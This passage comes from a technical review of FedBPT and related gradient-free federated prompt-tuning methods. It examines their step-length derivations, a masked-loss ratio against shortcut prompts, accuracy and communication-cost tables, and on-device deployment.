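With ten clients, eight local iterations, a population of 20 and all step lengths equal to 1, the sum covers five selected clients and eight iterations, so it equals 40. The denominator is 10 × 20 = 200, which gives $\sigma' = 2\sqrt{40/200} \approx 0.89$. A direct calculation for one client gives the same value. Each local iteration averages ten candidates, so with a spherical search distribution the mean moves about $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$ along each axis, and eight random moves of that size add up to about $\sqrt{8} \times 1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.89$.

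The derivation assumes that $C$ stays the same during a round. This is safe in 500 dimensions, where eight iterations hardly change it.

When all the step lengths equal the same $\sigma$, the number of clients cancels out and the formula becomes $\sigma' = \sigma\sqrt{2I/\lambda}$. With eight local iterations, the corrected step is shorter than the local one for populations above 16 and longer for populations below 16. The experiments use a default population of 5, which gives 1.79. (Half of 5 is not a whole number. A client that kept two candidates would need a value of 2.0.)

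Sun and colleagues report that without the correction, when the server uses a local step length directly, the model diverges. In their 2023 preprint, they explain that the server's move then looks too large, so the paths no longer adapt correctly. That explanation works at a population of 5, where the move would look 1.79 times too long and the server would keep raising the step length. At a population of 20, the move would look slightly too short, and the server would lower the step length instead. In the conference paper, they promise an explanation of the divergence but don't give one.

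If one follows Algorithm 1 literally, the correction can also make the clients' starting step length drift from round to round. The server passes $\sigma'$ to its CMA-ES update as the old step length, so the new step length starts from $\sigma'$. It then sends this new value to the clients, who use it for a single local iteration, although it describes the spread after a whole round. Under random selection, the clients' starting step length would grow by 79% per round at a population of 5 and shrink by 11% at a population of 20. Dividing by $\sqrt{2I/\lambda}$ before sending would remove the drift, but Algorithm 1 does not do this. The drift may do little harm, since the clients keep adjusting their own step lengths and Sun and colleagues found that accuracy hardly depended on the population between 5 and 20.

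### A client that learned one answer

Ranking clients by their own losses is risky with non-IID data. Suppose a children's hospital orders follow-up visits for nearly every patient. A prompt that makes the model answer "yes" to any note would have a very low loss there, and the server would rank that hospital near the top. The other hospitals would then start the next round from a mean partly based on this prompt.

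Sun and colleagues simulated such a client with AG's News, a collection of news articles in four topic classes. More than 90% of the client's training data belonged to class one. They tuned a prompt for RoBERTa on this data with plain Black-Box Tuning and tested it on 16 articles, three of which belonged to class one. The model classified 11 articles correctly without the prompt, but with it the model put every article in class one and got only three right. The test was small and covered only one client.

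The FedBPT paper argues that tuning without gradients is especially prone to this shortcut. A gradient combines information from the text and the label, whereas a loss mainly measures how close the predictions came to the labels and reflects the text only indirectly. This is plausible, but a client that trains with gradients minimises the same loss and can fall into the same shortcut.

The paper's results don't clearly support the argument either. FedPrompt, a federated method that trains soft prompts with gradients, lost 4.7 points of accuracy on film reviews when the data changed from IID to non-IID. A plain combination of FedAvg and Black-Box Tuning lost only 0.3 points. But it had less accuracy to lose, because it barely beat a hand-written prompt even on IID data.

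### Dividing by the loss on altered text

To discourage such shortcuts, FedBPT clients score candidates with a ratio instead of the plain loss:

$$\hat F_k(z) = \frac{L(f(Az; X_k), Y_k)}{L(f(Az; \tilde X_k), Y_k)}$$

$X_k$ stands for the client's real texts, $Y_k$ for the correct labels, and $\tilde X_k$ for the altered texts. A setting called the mask rate determines the share of tokens that the client replaces with random ones from the vocabulary. In the paper's example, "I have zero complaints about the restaurant" becomes "I have dog execution about the service". (Algorithm 1 divides the total losses, as here. A formula elsewhere in the paper divides the losses text by text and adds up the ratios, which can produce a different ranking.)

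A model shouldn't be confident of the right answer when the text no longer makes sense. If it is just as confident of that answer on nonsense, the prompt must be supplying it. Each iteration tests all candidates on the same altered texts, so the comparison between them is fair. Every candidate requires a second run of the model.

Some made-up losses for the children's hospital show how the ratio works and where it can go wrong:

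| Effect of the prompt | Loss on real notes | Loss on altered notes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to every note | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Answer depends on the note, unsure about nonsense | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Weak on real notes, confident "no" to nonsense | 0.60 | 3.00 | 0.20 |

The ratio moves the prompt that always produces "yes" from first place under plain loss to last, as intended. But it also puts the weak prompt first, even though that prompt gives the correct word a probability of only about 0.55 on real notes, compared with 0.82 for the prompt in the middle row.

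This happens because the ratio keeps falling as the loss on altered text rises. A model that is completely unsure between two words has a loss of 0.69, and according to the rationale there is no reason to push the loss higher. But a prompt that makes the model confidently wrong about nonsense scores better than one that leaves it unsure. The ratio also doesn't reflect the overall size of the losses, so a prompt with losses of 0.01 and 0.02 scores the same as one with losses of 1 and 2.

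Altered text doesn't always lose its meaning, either. The restaurant review above lost the words "zero complaints", but another review could lose 40% of its words and keep "wonderful". A good prompt should still lead to the right answer for that review, but this right answer makes the prompt's ratio worse.

Despite these flaws, the ratio improved accuracy in the paper's tests. Sun and colleagues varied the mask rate on non-IID data with RoBERTa:

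| Mask rate | Accuracy, film reviews | Accuracy, news topics |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain loss) | 84.86% | 78.28% |
| 0.2 | 85.21% | 80.92% |
| 0.4 | 86.03% | 81.03% |
| 0.6 | 86.47% | 80.75% |
| 0.8 | 86.12% | 80.83% |

At a mask rate of 0, the two texts would be identical and every candidate would score exactly 1, so that row uses the plain loss. On news topics, replacing a fifth of the words helped almost as much as replacing two fifths, and replacing four fifths helped by about the same amount. The benefit therefore doesn't depend much on how many words the client replaces. Some of the benefit could come from the random variation itself, which makes it harder to overfit a handful of training texts. A test on the client with one dominant class would be more direct, but the paper shows results for that client only with the plain loss.

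The first row also helps separate the effects of FedBPT's two additions. The plain combination of FedAvg and Black-Box Tuning scored 84.17% on film reviews and 76.46% on news topics. Replacing averaging with the server's own search added about 0.7 and 1.8 points, and the ratio added another 1.6 and 2.8, which is most of the improvement on both tasks. Sun and colleagues don't report how much the scores varied between runs, so a difference as small as 0.7 points may be due to chance.

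The ratio affects only the search inside each client. In step 6, the client computes the plain loss of its final mean, and the server ranks clients by that loss. The children's hospital is now less likely to propose a prompt that always produces "yes", but if it does, the loss will still be very low and the server will rank the hospital highly.

### From remote services to sealed apps

FedBPT's stated setting changed from remote services in the October 2023 preprint to sealed apps in the July 2024 conference version, but the algorithm stayed the same. The preprint's conclusion claims savings for devices and the companies that run the services, while the conference version's conclusion mentions only devices. Sun and colleagues' abstract now attributes the lack of access to "high encapsulation", the paper's term for sealing a model inside an app. The conference version adds a comparison with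 LoRA but keeps the same RoBERTa accuracy figures for every method in the preprint, so it includes no new test of FedBPT for the new setting.

With the default settings, a client runs the model on its texts about 80 times per round, and half of those runs use altered copies. In the preprint's setting, the model provider would receive the texts, real or altered, with every run.

The newer setting avoids this, but a sealed app doesn't automatically accept the prompt vectors that FedBPT needs. *Federated Black-box Prompt Tuning System for Large Language Models on the Edge* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes the work needed to run FedBPT on real hardware. The original experiments simulated the clients as objects in a Python program, and the server reached them through function calls. The demonstration used a Google Pixel 5 phone, a Raspberry Pi 5 and an NVIDIA Jetson TX2, with a compressed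 version of Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights.

To insert the soft prompt, Li and colleagues modified llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary devices. Their version computes the embeddings of the text, places the prompt vectors in front of them, and passes the result to the rest of the model. It also returns the model's raw output, which the client needs to compute a loss. FedBPT clients don't need to see or change the weights, but they do need to be able to insert vectors just after the model's first layer. Li and colleagues could add this access by editing the source code, but in a sealed commercial app the developer would have to provide it.

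## How accurate is FedBPT, and what does it cost?

Jingwei Sun and colleagues compared FedBPT with seven other ways of adapting a language model to three classification tasks. FedBPT came close to the best method on two tasks and fell about five points short on the third. Clients upload very little data, but the claimed communication savings leave out most of what they download. FedBPT also has almost no memory advantage over LoRA.

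### The tests

In SST-2, the model labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In Yelp, it does the same for customers' reviews of businesses, and in AG's News, it sorts articles into four topics. The researchers drew 40 training examples per class (80 for each review task and 160 for AG's News) and divided them among ten clients, so each client has about eight examples for a review task or sixteen for AG's News.

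For the IID tests, the researchers split the examples evenly. For the non-IID tests, they drew the split from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random proportions. Smaller values of its parameter α concentrate each client's data in fewer classes. They used only α = 1.0, so they didn't test FedBPT under stronger imbalance.

Four of the competing methods use gradients. Clients train and send every weight in FedAvg, LoRA adapters in FedLoRA, and only a soft prompt in FedPrompt. FedP-tuning adds a small recurrent network to FedPrompt to generate the prompt vectors, which raises the number of trainable values to 15 million.

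The other three don't. They are a hand-written prompt with no training, a method that puts up to five training examples in front of the text, and FedAvg-BBT, a plain combination of FedAvg and Black-Box Tuning.

The table gives accuracy in percent for RoBERTa-large, with the IID result before the slash and the non-IID result after it.

| Method | Trainable numbers | Film reviews | News topics | Business reviews |
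|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedP-tuning | 15 million | 90.60 / 87.16 | 88.17 / 86.11 | 93.61 / 91.63 |
| FedPrompt | 51,000 | 90.25 / 85.55 | 87.72 / 85.62 | 91.44 / 91.47 |
| FedLoRA | 786,000 | 84.60 / 84.53 | 77.85 / 75.90 | 88.52 / 88.20 |
| FedAvg | 355 million | 84.70 / 82.40 | 77.43 / 76.54 | 88.25 / 88.03 |
| FedBPT | 500 | 87.16 / 86.47 | 82.36 / 81.03 | 91.12 / 90.80 |
| FedAvg-BBT (plain combination) | 500 | 84.45 / 84.17 | 76.54 / 76.46 | 89.64 / 89.72 |
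| Examples in the prompt | 0 | 79.70 | 76.96 | 89.65 |
| Hand-written prompt | 0 | 83.60 | 75.75 | 88.37 |

### Where FedBPT keeps up with gradients

On non-IID data, FedBPT is within a point of FedPrompt and FedP-tuning on both review tasks, but on news topics it trails FedPrompt by 4.6 points and FedP-tuning by 5.1. FedBPT improved on the hand-written prompt by 5.3 points on the news task, about half of FedPrompt's 9.9-point gain. The paper's conclusion that FedBPT "matches the accuracy of gradient-based methods" therefore fits the two-class review tasks but not the four-class news task. Black-Box Tuning had a similar weakness on DBPedia, which has 14 classes, so search without gradients may have more trouble when there are more classes to separate.

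FedBPT beat FedPrompt by 0.9 points on non-IID film reviews, mainly because FedPrompt did much worse there than on IID data. On IID data, FedPrompt led by 3.1 points on film reviews, 5.4 on news and 0.3 on business reviews. FedBPT's 0.9-point lead is also small. Both scores are consistent with a test on the 872 sentences of SST-2's public validation set, where they would correspond to 754 and 746 correct answers. A score near 86% on that many sentences has a standard error of about 1.2 points, not counting variation from the random choice of training examples.

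FedBPT does seem stable when the data changes from IID to non-IID. It lost 0.7, 1.3 and 0.3 points on the three tasks, while FedP-tuning lost 3.4, 2.1 and 2.0. Yao and colleagues summarise FedPrompt's original results as showing minimal accuracy loss on both kinds of data, which is hard to reconcile with the 4.7 points FedPrompt lost on film reviews here. The small training sets may explain the difference.

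FedAvg and FedLoRA did surprisingly badly, scoring barely above the hand-written prompt or below it. Sun and colleagues conclude that tuning a model's weights isn't feasible when clients have so few labelled examples. However, in the Black-Box Tuning experiments, full fine-tuning on only 16 examples per class beat a hand-written prompt by 16 points on average. Those experiments used centralized data and a different set of tasks, but the contrast suggests that better training settings might have helped FedAvg and FedLoRA. This is hard to judge because the FedBPT paper doesn't give their learning rates or numbers of local steps.

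The researchers repeated the comparison with the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, released by Meta in 2023. On non-IID data, FedBPT improved on the hand-written prompts by more than 12 points on film reviews, 11 on news and 13 on business reviews. On IID news, it slightly outperformed FedPrompt. The gains over hand-written prompts are much larger than with RoBERTa, but they depend on how good those prompts were, and the researchers used only one per task. For film reviews, they gave Llama 2 the prompt "What is the sentiment of this sentence" and read off its answer. A tuned prompt can gain a lot here just by getting the model to answer with one of the expected words.

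### Population size and altered text

Accuracy on film reviews and news hardly differed between local populations of 5 and 20, so Sun and colleagues recommend a small population to save computation. Five is low for CMA-ES, as Hansen's default for 500 dimensions is 22. But ten clients with five candidates each test 50 in total per local iteration, and the server then combines the best results, which may make up for the small local populations.

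FedBPT's use of cross-entropy loss probably helps too. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* tests a related family of methods on Qwen2.5, a newer model, with school mathematics problems. Tuning succeeds with a population of one when the score is cross-entropy, but often needs about 30 when answers are scored only as right or wrong. The study attributes most of this gap to the design and scaling of the score. Cross-entropy can distinguish between candidates even when they all give the same answers, so a few candidates are enough to produce a ranking.

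In the second ablation, every mask rate above zero beat the plain loss. FedBPT's non-IID scores in the main comparison use the best rate for each task, 0.6 for film reviews and 0.4 for news. The paper doesn't mention a separate validation set for choosing the rate. If the researchers chose it by test accuracy, the scores are slightly too high. Using 0.4 for both tasks would have lowered the film-review score by 0.4 points, and using 0.6 for both would have lowered the news score by 0.3 points.

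### What clients send and receive

According to the FedBPT paper, the method cuts one device's communication per round from 120 megabytes with FedP-tuning to 4 kilobytes. Both figures are the number of trainable values (15 million for FedP-tuning and 500 for FedBPT) multiplied by eight bytes. Many systems use four bytes or fewer per value, which would reduce the figures for all the methods by the same factor.

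The larger problem is that 4 kilobytes covers only the prompt vector. Both the paper's description and its Algorithm 1 have the server send every client the covariance matrix at the start of each round, and the appendix on experimental settings mentions no exception. The matrix's 250,000 entries take up 2 megabytes at the paper's own rate. Counting everything in Algorithm 1 gives these costs for RoBERTa, alongside the memory use that Sun and colleagues measured on film reviews:

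| Method | Download per round | Upload per round | Client's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedBPT | 2.0 MB | 0.004 MB | 1.8 GB |
| FedPrompt | 0.4 MB | 0.4 MB | 5.8 GB |
| FedLoRA | 6.3 MB | 6.3 MB | 2.0 GB |
| FedP-tuning | 120 MB | 120 MB | 6.1 GB |
| FedAvg | 2,840 MB | 2,840 MB | 7.2 GB |

FedBPT therefore uploads 100 times less than FedPrompt but downloads about five times more, so its total traffic is about 2.4 times higher. The paper's headline claim of a more than 500,000-fold saving over FedAvg holds for uploads alone. With downloads included, the saving is about 2,800-fold.

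FedBPT compares better with FedPrompt on larger models. Llama 2's embeddings have 4,096 numbers each, so a fifty-vector prompt has 204,800, and FedPrompt clients exchange 3.3 megabytes per round, counting uploads and downloads. FedBPT still searches over 500 numbers and exchanges 2.0 megabytes. Sun and colleagues emphasise this advantage, which will keep growing as embeddings get longer.

The server also distributes the random matrix $A$ once. At eight bytes per number, $A$ takes up 205 megabytes for RoBERTa, as much as 500 rounds of FedPrompt downloads, and 819 megabytes for Llama 2. Generating $A$ from a shared random seed would eliminate this transfer.

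An implementation could also avoid most of the repeated download. The covariance matrix is symmetric, so sending half of it is enough, although that half is still 1 megabyte. An implementation could go further by keeping the cloud round but never sending a matrix. This might reduce accuracy only slightly, because the search barely changes the matrix in 500 dimensions, but the paper doesn't test this.

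### Memory and computation

Sun and colleagues report that FedBPT uses less than a third of the memory of gradient-based methods. That is correct for FedPrompt, FedP-tuning and FedAvg, but FedLoRA needs only 2.0 gigabytes, about 11% more than FedBPT. The claim dates from the 2023 preprint, which did not include FedLoRA. Sun and colleagues added the FedLoRA measurement to the conference version but did not change the claim.

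FedLoRA's low figure is puzzling next to FedPrompt's 5.8 gigabytes, because both methods back-propagate through nearly the whole network. In both, the weights take up about 1.4 gigabytes and the trainable values a few megabytes at most. Some of the gap may come from FedPrompt's soft prompt, which adds fifty vectors to the input. A film review may have only 20 or 30 tokens, so the prompt can triple the input's length, and back-propagation has to store intermediate values for every position. Different batch sizes could also have contributed, but the paper doesn't give them. FedBPT's clients avoid this storage because they only run the model forwards, so they can discard each layer's values once the next layer has used them.

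FedBPT avoids back-propagation but needs many more forward passes. In each round, a client runs the model over its texts 81 times (5 candidates × 8 iterations × 2 versions of the texts, plus one run for the loss it reports). That is 648 single-text forward passes per client per round with eight film reviews, and 1,296 with sixteen news articles. When the weights are frozen, a backward pass takes roughly as much computation as a forward pass, so a FedPrompt client could make about 40 training passes over its data with the same computation. Sun and colleagues report neither the number of rounds nor the running time, so the total computation and time for training are unknown for every method.

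On a phone, computation can easily take longer than communication. Suppose a device processes ten tokens per second with Llama 2, and each review has 25 tokens plus the fifty prompt vectors. The 648 passes then cover 48,600 positions and take 81 minutes. Llama 2 processes text from left to right, so a client could process each prompt once and reuse the result for all its texts, which would reduce the time to about 30 minutes. Downloading 2 megabytes at 10 megabits per second takes less than two seconds. Under these assumptions, the number of forward passes affects the total time far more than any difference in how much data FedBPT and FedPrompt exchange.

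### On real devices

Li and colleagues showed in 2024 that FedBPT can run outside a simulation, using a phone and two small computers. They presented the system in a three-page demonstration paper at MobiCom, a mobile computing conference. The abstract describes the on-device tuning as efficient but gives no running times, energy use or accuracy.

The demonstration supports one of the practical arguments for FedBPT. Llama 2's 7 billion weights would take up 28 gigabytes at four bytes each, far more than a phone's memory, but only 3.5 gigabytes at four bits each, a common level of compression. Software for running such compressed models on phones is mainly built for forward passes. FedBPT can use this software with modest changes, while a method that back-propagates also needs a training program. Sun and colleagues concede that gradient-based methods are sometimes more accurate, but argue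 that many devices may not be able to run them.

A three-device setup is still very different from a deployment on phones. The accuracy tests used ten clients that were always available, but real phones are often offline and may join only once. Phone owners would also have to label some texts, because each client needs correct answers to compute a loss.

### Newer models and later work

The tests use a 2019 model and a 2023 model on tasks where a few words are enough to determine the answer. Even RoBERTa, the 2019 model, classifies 88% of the business reviews correctly with a hand-written prompt. A 2026 model can probably do these tasks well from a plain instruction, so tuning the prompt would have less room to improve accuracy.

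Many current uses of language models involve writing long answers, solving problems in several steps or using tools. Comparing the scores of a few words in a blank doesn't measure success at these tasks. Clients would need example answers or some other way to score the model's output, and if the model had to write out an answer for every candidate prompt, each of the 648 tests would take much longer. FedBPT's experiments also don't show whether a random slice of 500 dimensions contains prompts that improve performance on these tasks.

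*Efficient Federated Prompt Tuning for Black-box Large Pre-trained Models* (2023), which proposed a different federated method in the same month as the FedBPT preprint, has the same limitation. It acknowledges that its experiments focus on "rudimentary" language and image tasks.

It would also be useful for other researchers to repeat FedBPT's accuracy tests, because the training sets were small and Sun and colleagues did not report how much the results varied between runs. In their 2025 survey, Guo and colleagues call FedBPT "an early exploration". Their list of follow-up work contains the edge-device system, which shares several authors with the original paper, and a number of alternative methods, but no repetition of the original experiments. Sun and colleagues have released their code in NVIDIA FLARE, a toolkit for federated learning, so others can rerun the comparison on newer models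 without reimplementing the method.

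## What other federated methods tune a model without gradients?

FedBPT clients have to insert vectors into the model, but the interfaces to most commercial models accept only text. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *FedDTPT* and add that a soft prompt works only with the model it was tuned on. Several later methods therefore search for prompts made of real tokens.

A text prompt solves only part of the problem, because the client also needs to measure how well each prompt works. Some interfaces return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which the client can use to compute a loss. Others return only an answer, which the client can mark as right or wrong.

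Other methods are meant for clients that have the whole model but lack the memory for back-propagation or the bandwidth to send the weights. These clients tune every weight and exchange only random seeds and single numbers.

### Learning probabilities over tokens

*Fed-BBPT* is the method proposed in *Efficient Federated Prompt Tuning for Black-box Large Pre-trained Models*. Clients train a small prompt generator, and the server averages the generators' parameters as in FedAvg. For text classification, the generator is a table of probabilities with one row for each position in the prompt and one column for each candidate token. A round goes like this:

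1. The server sends the table to the clients.
2. Each client draws several prompts at random, picking the token for each position according to that row's probabilities.
3. It sends each prompt to the model with a batch of its own texts and obtains the loss.
4. It raises the probabilities of tokens from prompts that did better than average and lowers those from prompts that did worse.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4, it sends its table to the server, which averages all the tables.

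The table lets a client adjust a discrete prompt in small steps, for example by raising the probability of "appointment" from 0.30 to 0.35. Step 4 uses an estimate called a policy gradient:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{I-1}\sum_{r=1}^{I}(\ell_r - \bar\ell)\,\nabla \log P(\Phi_r)$$

Here $I$ is the number of prompts drawn, $\ell_r$ is the loss of prompt $\Phi_r$, $\bar\ell$ is the average loss, and $P(\Phi_r)$ is the probability of drawing that prompt. If three prompts have losses of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their weights in the sum are −0.2, 0 and 0.2. A step against $\hat g$ makes the first prompt's tokens more likely and the third's less likely. The derivative is taken only with respect to the client's own table, so the client needs only the losses from the model.

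The researchers tested this version with RoBERTa-large on seven GLUE tasks, using five clients with eight examples per class each. It averaged 52.1, compared with 47.3 for a hand-written prompt. The same tuning method on one machine averaged 52.7 with only 16 examples per class, while the five clients had 40 per class in total. When the researchers compared the methods on two of the tasks with equal total amounts of data, the federated version did better.

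Fed-BBPT uses other generators for other tasks. To find a good written instruction, each client uses InstructZero, and the server combines the clients' soft prompts. This version works through a text-only interface, but someone must run the open model that writes the instructions, which weakens the claim that clients need no large model. The federated version matched or beat InstructZero on most of the 21 tasks tested.

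### Reducing the number of queries

Clients that use a commercial model usually pay for every query. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *FedOne*, use the same kind of probability table but let only one client take part in each round. With $K$ clients per round, each round costs $K$ times as many queries, but training doesn't progress $K$ times as fast. They derive the number of queries needed to reach a given level of convergence:

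$$Q(K) = c\left(c_1\sqrt{K} + \frac{c_2}{\sqrt{K}}\right)^2$$

The constants $c$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ don't depend on $K$. According to the paper's analysis, $Q$ is smallest at a value of $K$ below 1, so using one client per round gives the lowest achievable $Q$, but training takes more rounds.

With 100 clients and RoBERTa-large, FedOne averaged 54.9 on the seven GLUE tasks, compared with 52.7 for soft prompts trained with gradients under the same one-client rule. Going from ten clients per round to one reduced the queries from 20,000 to 2,000 and the training time from 40 minutes to 4. Judging by the counts of messages to the server, however, both runs lasted 100 rounds, so the tenfold savings came from using a tenth as many clients per round and don't show that the two runs reached the same accuracy. A small experiment on MNIST is better evidence because it tracked progress per query, and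 one client per round did best.

Wang and colleagues also tuned prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model. Its interface returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, so they ended each input with a question such as "equivalent? yes or no" to make both answers appear among the 20. The average score was 59.6 without a prompt, 54.4 with a random prompt and 64.3 with a tuned one. FedOne therefore works with text prompts but requires an interface that returns token probabilities.

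As with every method here that uses a remote model, each query also sends the client's own texts to the model provider.

### Searching with answers alone

FedDTPT tunes a prompt using the large model's answers, without their probabilities. The server sends clients a prompt in real words, which can start as a plain description of the task. Each client uses a masked language model, which fills in blanks in text as RoBERTa does, to change some of the prompt's tokens. The client tries the new prompt on its texts, compares the large model's answers with the correct labels, and feeds the changes and the resulting accuracy back to the masked model before the next attempt.

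Every client also mixes a small, balanced public dataset into each test. A prompt that always produces "yes" would get about half of the public examples wrong, so a client such as the children's hospital is less likely to settle on one.

The server can't average words, so it looks up an embedding for each token in the clients' prompts and groups similar tokens with a clustering algorithm. It keeps one token from each group, the one most similar to the tokens in other clients' prompts, and puts the chosen tokens in their original order. Wu and colleagues also tried averaging the embeddings, which reduced the accuracy of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on film reviews from 95.6% to 57.8%.

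They tested FedDTPT with ten clients on seven two-class tasks from GLUE:

| Method | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| FedDTPT | 95.3% | 93.7% |
| Hand-written prompt | 88.8% | 89.4% |
| FedPrompt (uses gradients) | 84.4% | 88.5% |
| FedAvg-BBT | 53.8% | 57.8% |

The lower two rows suggest that the competing methods didn't get a fair test. FedPrompt did worse than an untrained prompt, and FedAvg-BBT did little better than guessing. Ten of FedAvg-BBT's 14 individual scores are multiples of 1/32, so the researchers may have tested it on very few examples. The 4-to-7-point gain over the hand-written prompts is more informative. The comparison doesn't include FedBPT.

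A prompt in real words can also transfer to another model. Prompts tuned on DeepSeek beat the hand-written ones on six of the seven tasks when used with Llama, and the same was true of prompts tuned on Llama and used with DeepSeek. This matters to clients whose provider often replaces its models, because they would have to retune a soft prompt each time. *FDPT* (Wu, 2025) applies a similar approach to models that process both images and text, again using only the models' text answers.

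### Choosing from a list of prompts

In *FedPOB* (Lu, Hong and colleagues, 2025), each client starts with a list of complete prompts, which a language model can write, and has to find the best one in few tests, rather than build a prompt token by token. This is a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to divide a limited number of plays between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that might be better.

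A FedPOB client uses an embedding model to turn each prompt $p$ into a vector $u(p)$, and assumes that the prompt's score is roughly a weighted sum of the vector's entries, with weights $\theta$. It repeats three steps:

1. It picks the prompt with the highest value of

$$\hat\theta^{\top} u(p) + \nu\sqrt{u(p)^{\top} V^{-1} u(p)}$$

where the first term is the predicted score and the second is larger for prompts unlike those tested so far. The constant $\nu$ sets how much the client explores.

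2. It tests the prompt and obtains a score $s$, such as the share of correct answers.
3. It adds $uu^{\top}$ to a matrix $W$ and $su$ to a vector $b$.

When one client has gathered enough new information, it requests an exchange. All clients then upload what they have added to $W$ and $b$, and the server adds everything up and returns the totals. Each client uses these totals to compute $V = \lambda I + W$ and $\hat\theta = V^{-1}b$, where $\lambda$ is a small constant. This is regularised linear regression, which needs only the two totals, so the clients get the same estimate of $\theta$ as if they had pooled their full lists of tested prompts and scores.

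The totals hide the individual tests only if a client runs several before uploading. If it uploads after a single test, the server can work out the prompt's embedding and its score from $uu^{\top}$ and $su$. Lu and colleagues assume a trusted server.

They tested FedPOB with GPT-3.5 Turbo, giving all methods the same budget of validation queries:

| Method | Instruction Induction (22 tasks) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
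|---|---|---|
| FedPOB, 1 client | 0.663 | 0.596 |
| FedPOB, 3 clients | 0.701 | 0.616 |
| FedPOB, 10 clients | 0.712 | 0.625 |
| FedOne, 10 clients | 0.645 | 0.605 |
| PromptBreeder, not federated | 0.665 | 0.618 |

Most of the benefit came from the first three clients. PromptBreeder, which has a language model repeatedly rewrite prompts and keeps the best, scored within 0.01 of FedPOB on the harder set without any collaboration.

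All clients in these experiments worked on the same task and differed only in their lists of prompts. The results therefore show that clients can usefully share the search, but not that they can combine different private data. Hospitals with different patients, for example, would get different scores for the same prompt, and a single $\theta$ might fit none of them well.

A second version, FedPOB-Pref, needs no scores. The client tests two prompts at a time and records which one gave the better response, which a user can judge without a list of correct answers. With ten clients it reached 0.848 on Instruction Induction after 50 exchanges, while an earlier method reached 0.824 after 1,500. The researchers simulated the preferences from accuracy scores instead of collecting them from real users. Both versions of FedPOB work through a text-only interface.

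### Tuning every weight with seeds and single numbers

FedMeZO saves memory by replacing back-propagation in FedAvg with the two-point slope estimate. *Federated Full-Parameter Tuning of Billion-Sized Language Models* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested it on a model with 1.3 billion weights, where it used 3.5 gigabytes of memory, compared with 17.8 for FedAvg. FedMeZO clients still exchanged the full weights, about 5 gigabytes per round.

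Qin and colleagues' method, FedKSeed, avoids sending the weights. Each two-point estimate is a random direction multiplied by one number, the slope of the loss along that direction. The direction has as many entries as the model has weights, but a pseudorandom generator can reproduce it from a single starting number, the *seed*.

Suppose a client uses the direction $z_7$, generated from seed 7, and finds a slope of −0.2. It only has to send 7 and −0.2. Any party with the same generator and the same model can rebuild $z_7$ and take the same step, $w \leftarrow w + 0.2\,\eta z_7$. At four bytes per number, the client sends 8 bytes per step, however large the model is.

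A client that joins late has to repeat every step the others have taken. If 50 clients each take 200 steps per round, that is 300,000 steps after 30 rounds, which Qin and colleagues estimate would take more than 60 hours on an Apple M2 computer.

FedKSeed therefore takes all its directions from a fixed pool of $K = 4{,}096$ seeds. Steps along the same direction simply add up, so the server keeps one running total $a_j$ for each seed. A client rebuilds the current model from the original weights $w_0$:

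$$w = w_0 - \eta\sum_{j=1}^{K} a_j z_j$$

This takes at most 4,096 steps, no matter how many rounds have passed. A client's messages in one round have the following sizes:

| Message | Contents | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Download | one seed that generates the pool, and 4,096 totals | 4 + 4,096 × 4 = 16,388 |
| Upload | a seed and a slope for each of 200 steps | 200 × 8 = 1,600 |
| Total | | 17,988 |

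The formula for $w$ also shows that FedKSeed, like Black-Box Tuning, searches a random subspace. FedKSeed's subspace has 4,096 dimensions, one per seed, and lies in the space of weights instead of prompts. Accuracy fell with fewer than about 1,024 seeds and stopped improving above 4,096, because a larger pool of seeds leaves fewer steps for each direction.

Qin and colleagues tested FedKSeed on Natural Instructions, a collection of tasks that require written answers. Each of 738 clients had a different task, and the test used 119 other tasks. With a 3-billion-weight LLaMA model, FedKSeed scored 29.8 on Rouge-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer. Federated LoRA scored 28.1 and FedAvg 27.9. These gaps are small given that scores varied by 0.5 to 0.8 points between runs.

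FedPrompt, which did well at classification in FedBPT's experiments, scored only 9.0 and hadn't converged after 40 rounds. It did much better on another dataset with the smaller model, so prompt tuning doesn't fail in general. Still, good results on classification may not carry over to longer answers.

DeComFL also uses shared seeds and slopes. *Efficient Exact Unlearning for Federated Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Yin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes DeComFL's communication as independent of the model's size. The paper's own method uses a seed pool like FedKSeed's to remove a person's data from a trained model. If a patient withdraws consent, deleting their note from the hospital's files doesn't undo its influence on the weights. The training history takes up little space when it consists of seeds, slopes and a record of which examples each step used. The system finds the first step that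 used the deleted note and repeats the training from there.

The result follows the same probability distribution as retraining from scratch without the note. A second version adds random noise to the updates so it can keep some of the affected steps. Yin and colleagues report up to 56.1% less total deletion time than re-optimising the model.

A short list of numbers can nevertheless contain most of what a gradient would reveal. In *EvoFed* (Rahimi, Bhatti and colleagues, 2023), clients train by ordinary back-propagation and then measure how far the new weights are from many randomly altered copies of the old ones. Each client sends only these distances. The server generates the same copies from a shared seed and uses the distances to approximate the client's update. On two image datasets, this shrank the messages by more than 98% with accuracy similar to FedAvg's. FedKSeed's slopes also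 measure the gradient along known directions, whereas a FedBPT client sends the end point of a search.

### What each server receives

In their basic form, all these methods let the server see each client's message separately. Secure aggregation could hide the individual messages wherever the server only needs a sum or an average. FedKSeed clients would then have to send a total for every seed, about 16 kilobytes in all, so that the server could add up the totals across clients.

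Secure aggregation doesn't fit the other methods as easily. FedBPT's server has to rank the clients by loss, and FedDTPT's server has to compare the words in the clients' prompts. In FedOne, each round's sum contains only one client's update.

The table gives upload sizes per client per round, counting four bytes for each number or token. The Fed-BBPT figure comes from FedOne's tests of the same kind of probability table, and the FedPOB figure assumes embeddings of 768 numbers.

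| Method | Access needed | What the client sends | Upload size | Does the server see individual updates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
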